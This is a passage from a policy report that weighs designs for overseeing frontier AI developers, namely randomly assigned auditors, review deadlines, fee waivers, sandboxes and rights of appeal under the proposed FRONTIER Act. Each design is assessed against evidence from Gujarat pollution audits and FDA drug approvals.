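Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely put a factory within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms (15 of 34 in the second year) worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the factory had not hired them. The difference therefore came from the incentives rather than better auditors.

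About six months after the last audit, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a factory could pay its assigned auditor on the side if there were no repeat readings, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if factories chose their auditors. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries.

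### The AI companies' auditors

The six signers of the September accord have until 31 December to hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. These auditors may behave better, since a well-known firm has more reputation to lose than a cheap local laboratory. But an auditor with two AI clients loses half of that business if one leaves, so it has a strong reason to keep both happy.

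The Super Intelligence Force could copy most of the Gujarat design. It could approve a list of auditors, assign them by a public draw and pay them from a levy on the signers. Without a public draw, officials could assign the harshest auditor to a company they disliked. CAISI could repeat one test in five without warning. It would need the exact version of the model that the auditor used, because developers update their models and a model can answer the same question differently each time.

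A harder problem is that the AI companies are to write their own minimum standards by the end of January, whereas Gujarat had legal limits for sulphur dioxide and other pollutants. An honest auditor might therefore report that a company had met a standard it had made easy. The accord also has no penalties, and the Gujarat factories cleaned up because they expected them.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, expects the six companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that sets and polices rules for its members. He thinks nobody will trust it if they alone define safety. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers, has thousands of members and includes public-interest directors on its board. He wants the AI body to include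 hospitals and banks that use frontier models, government laboratories and public-interest groups, with a right to take their advice to a government overseer if the body rejects it. This would make it harder for the six to write rules that suit only themselves. But as Nguyen describes it, the new members would be advisers, so the companies could still outvote or outlast them.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026, would require outside review. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one and give it access to their unredacted records at any time. A verifier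 that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases carried. But Gujarat also licensed its pollution auditors, and under the summary's wording the developer would still hire the verifier. The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves far more room for leniency than a pollution reading does. The bill requires a yearly government report on whether verifiers remain independent of the industry. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and could use them to assign verifiers at random.

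### What the FDA's clock did

If the authority that clears infusion pumps had to answer every application within 60 days, it could not spend five extra months on Alder's pump in retaliation for the chief executive's criticism of the minister. A deadline removes one of the easiest ways to punish a firm, and it lets a newcomer with little cash plan ahead.

The FDA has had review deadlines since the user-fee law of 1992, when it promised to finish nine in ten reviews on time. The limit is six months for priority drugs and ten months for standard drugs, which had a 12-month limit until the law was renewed in 1997. If the FDA misses its targets, it risks losing the fees that pay many of its reviewers.

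*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) traced the effect of review deadlines on 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before 1992, there was no surge in the sixth month. For standard drugs, the approval rate surged in the twelfth month under the first limit and in the tenth month under the second.

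The researchers then compared what happened to 337 of the drugs after approval. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Because these are ratios of odds rather than probabilities, if 5 percent of other drugs get a new warning, the matching figure for drugs approved just before a deadline is about 15 percent.

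Both estimates are imprecise because few drugs receive warnings or are withdrawn. Their standard errors imply a range of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that reviewers cut short the work that comes last, such as consulting outside experts and settling the label. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee, and FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that they rushed to finish labels. Alternatively, drugs with doubtful evidence may take reviewers up to the deadline, and would have had problems whenever the agency approved them. However, the comparison group includes drugs that ran past the deadline, which were probably difficult too, and the results held when the researchers matched drugs with similar characteristics. They concede that matching cannot rule out differences they did not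 measure.

The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of the finding. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that 14 percent of drugs approved near a deadline later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 percent of others. The agency said it could not reproduce the numbers. In Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, a senior official objected that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready," according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

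Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and said many more were missing from the agency's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected warning rates as 15 percent for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent for the 226 others, a gap that barely changed from his original figures. But only 28 percent of the drugs in his data were approved near a deadline, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's "vast majority". The two sides may have counted different things, since a drug can get its first answer on time but be approved only after a second round.

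Studies of overall review speed are more favorable to the FDA. *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety* (Grabowski, 2008) examined new drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002 and did not find a significant link between review time and serious adverse events. Both results can be true if the harm comes from rushing the end of a review rather than from reviewing quickly throughout.

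Abolishing formal deadlines would not end rushed decisions, because officials also rush when no law sets a date. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that 18.64 percent of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the 8.3 percent expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays, and drugs approved during these surges had more adverse effects. Cohen and colleagues suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or holding some drugs from busy periods for a second look before the final decision.

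Officials can also get around a deadline. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a rejection just before the deadline often sends the work back to the company, at little risk to the agency's reputation. The pump authority could reject Alder on day 59, ask for one more test and still meet its deadline. A deadline works against favouritism only if officials must also give reasons.

The June order limits the government's early access to AI models to 30 days but sets no limit on the trusted-partner stage that follows. A single deadline for both stages would protect developers better but put more pressure on testers. Suppose the deadline is 30 days, a team needs 25 days to test a model properly, and two models arrive on 1 and 5 October. The team has until 4 November to do 50 days of work, which leaves about 17 days for each model. Hiring more testers would help more than extending the deadline.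 *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003), a study of 843 drug applications, found that the amount of funding for FDA staff mattered much more to review times than whether the money came from industry fees. A mistake made in a rushed review is also easier to undo with a closed model than with an open-weight one.

### Help for newcomers

The FDA charged about $4.3 million to review a full new drug application in the 2025 fiscal year. A company with fewer than 500 employees can ask the agency to waive the fee on its first application. The waiver lowers the cost of entry, but the company must still pay for its trials and has no track record with the reviewers.

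Formal meetings deal with part of that second problem. A company requests a meeting of a set type and sends its questions in advance. The agency aims to hold it within 30 days if a drug programme has stalled, within 60 days for most milestones (such as the start of human trials), and within 75 days for most other questions. The meeting is free, and the agency sends the company official minutes within 30 days of it. After approving a drug, the agency publishes many of these minutes with the trade secrets removed.

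Companies request thousands of these meetings a year, and the FDA has missed some of its scheduling targets as the number has grown. High take-up does not show that the meetings narrow the gap between large and small firms, because large firms use them too. The timing of publication would suit AI well, because officials could keep minutes secret while a model is unannounced and release them after its launch.

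A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try a product on a limited number of customers, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one for financial firms in 2016. In its first two rounds 146 firms applied and 50 got in. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues later estimated that firms in the sandbox raised about 15 percent more capital after entry than comparable firms outside it. Investors may have treated admission as a sign of the regulator's approval. If so, the sandbox helped the small firms that officials admitted and put the others at a disadvantage.

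Regulatory sandboxes have had less take-up in AI. Utah's AI office, which can relax state rules for trials, began in 2024 with a single company, ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot for teenagers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted that year, required every member state to set up an AI sandbox and give small firms priority and, in general, free entry.

These schemes suit products built on AI models better than the models themselves. The American framework has no binding rules to relax, and a staged release to trusted partners is already a supervised trial. A small frontier developer would gain more from rehearsal. CAISI could test its weaker models before it builds one that needs review, so that the testers come to know the company. Carpenter's formula for a learning regulator, from his 2004 model, gives a rough idea of the benefit. There, the well-known Birch waited 1 unit of time and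 the unknown Cedar 1.5. If rehearsals halve the regulator's doubt about Cedar as a company (V falls from 1 to 0.5), its wait becomes

t = 1/0.5 − 1/(1 + 0.5) ≈ 1.33

so halving the doubt closes only a third of the gap.

### Written reasons and a right of appeal

A right of appeal is of little use to a firm that doesn't have the money to wait for a ruling. ReGen won its case over the Menaflex implant three years after the FDA withdrew the device, too late to save the company. Anthropic waited from March to August for its first full ruling on the Pentagon's designation.

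The FRONTIER Act is meant to shorten that wait. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend a frontier model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a material chance that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a cyber weapon. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a fresh finding. Every order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. A developer could demand a fast hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

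If this bill had been law in June, the Secretary could still have taken Fable off the market at once, because a provisional order could have covered the whole 18-day suspension. But he would have had to name the danger and tell Anthropic on 12 June what would end the ban. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's main defence was that other public models could find the same flaws, so the Secretary would have had to answer that argument at a hearing.

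The bill has gaps that matter to access-based approval:

- Officials could still ask a developer to hold back a model, as they asked OpenAI, without issuing an order. The developer would at least know how much an order required.
- The emergency power would be the only federal means of restricting a frontier model "on imminent-catastrophic-risk grounds". A department could cite some other ground, such as export control, and leave a court to decide whether the reason was genuine.
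- The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by rule, but the summary does not mention a power to lower it. A dangerous model trained with less computing would fall outside both the emergency power and the protections.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on catastrophic risk, and its sponsors' summary names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. State attorneys general could instead enforce the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Large developers would get the single set of rules they have long wanted, and smaller ones would have lighter duties, since annual audits would apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors cut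 the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days in an earlier draft to 72 hours, and added a public register of large developers.

Appeals have drawbacks too. Large companies can best afford them, and an official who expects a lawsuit may prefer a quiet request to a formal order. Still, the steel tariff programme suggests that banning appeals does not stop them, because a well-placed objector got decisions reopened in private.

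The October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the September letter to the president, would make companies report how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials now depend on companies to volunteer this information, and a company can time its disclosures to suit its case. Requiring every developer to report would weaken that advantage, though it would not limit what officials do with the information.

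The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, so the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections need not end the effort. But the bill lapses unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If it lapses, the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House with new committee chairs.

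### Would drug-style approval fit AI?

The FRONTIER Act does not require permission before release. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell identify four mismatches that would make a simple copy of drug approval a poor fit for frontier models.

An AI model is hard to define as a product because its developer can retrain it or connect it to new tools a week after approval, whereas a pill's formula stays the same. Its harms are also more uncertain than a drug's side effects. Nobody can list them all or estimate their probabilities, so nobody can design a single trial that would settle whether a model is safe. A model can also harm people who never used it, as when someone uses one to attack a hospital's computers. Responsibility is divided among the company that trains a model, those that adapt it and those that deploy it.

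Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that approval is hopeless, because they think regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better tests would remove some of the difficulty.

Their argument also bears on access. The FDA can judge most drugs by a trial whose outcome measure the company and the agency agreed on in advance. If officials cannot say what the product is or which harm they are testing for, their criteria will be vague, and firms will have to negotiate over what the criteria mean. Congress could therefore give an agency the FDA's power to refuse approval and still end up with approval that depends on access to officials. An agreed measure, such as a severity scale for jailbreaks that outsiders have helped to write, should come before any veto power that depends on it.

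### The designs compared

The table rates each design against the critics' four charges. "Strong" means an experiment or a close comparison supports the effect, "some" means the evidence is weaker, and "reasoning" means the effect is plausible but untested. "Risk" marks a way the design could make matters worse.

| Design | Favours incumbents | Weakens requirements | Shuts out smaller and foreign developers | Rewards friends and punishes critics |
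|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Reasoning: newcomers can prepare for the same test | Reasoning: readers can spot a weaker rule | Reasoning: outsiders learn whether the rules cover them | Mixed: political ties still mattered in the China tariff exemptions |
| Public files and contact logs | Little help: newcomers have few meetings to record | Some: the files helped auditors to find suspicious steel contacts | Reasoning: rivals can answer arguments they can read | Some: political ties made no difference to steel exclusions, but donations need no meeting |
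| Auditors assigned by lot and centrally paid | Reasoning: a shared fund spreads the cost | Strong in Gujarat, untested for AI | Reasoning: small firms need not find an auditor | Risk unless the draw is public |
| Auditors that the company hires | Risk: large companies are the most valuable clients | Strong evidence of false reports in Gujarat | Risk: small firms bear the full cost | No clear effect |
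| Deadlines | Reasoning: a limit on how much longer newcomers wait | Risk, with some evidence from drugs | Reasoning: firms short of cash can plan | Reasoning: prevents delay but not refusal |
| Fee waivers and meetings with minutes | Reasoning: lower costs, but no track record | No clear effect | Reasoning: heavy use, untested benefit | Reasoning: minutes are evidence in a dispute |
| Sandboxes and rehearsals | Some, from British finance | Risk: trials relax the rules | Some for firms that get in | Risk: officials choose who enters |
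| Written reasons, hearings and court review | Risk: large firms can best afford to appeal | Reasoning: reasons expose poor decisions | Reasoning: useful only if rulings come quickly | Some: Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington |
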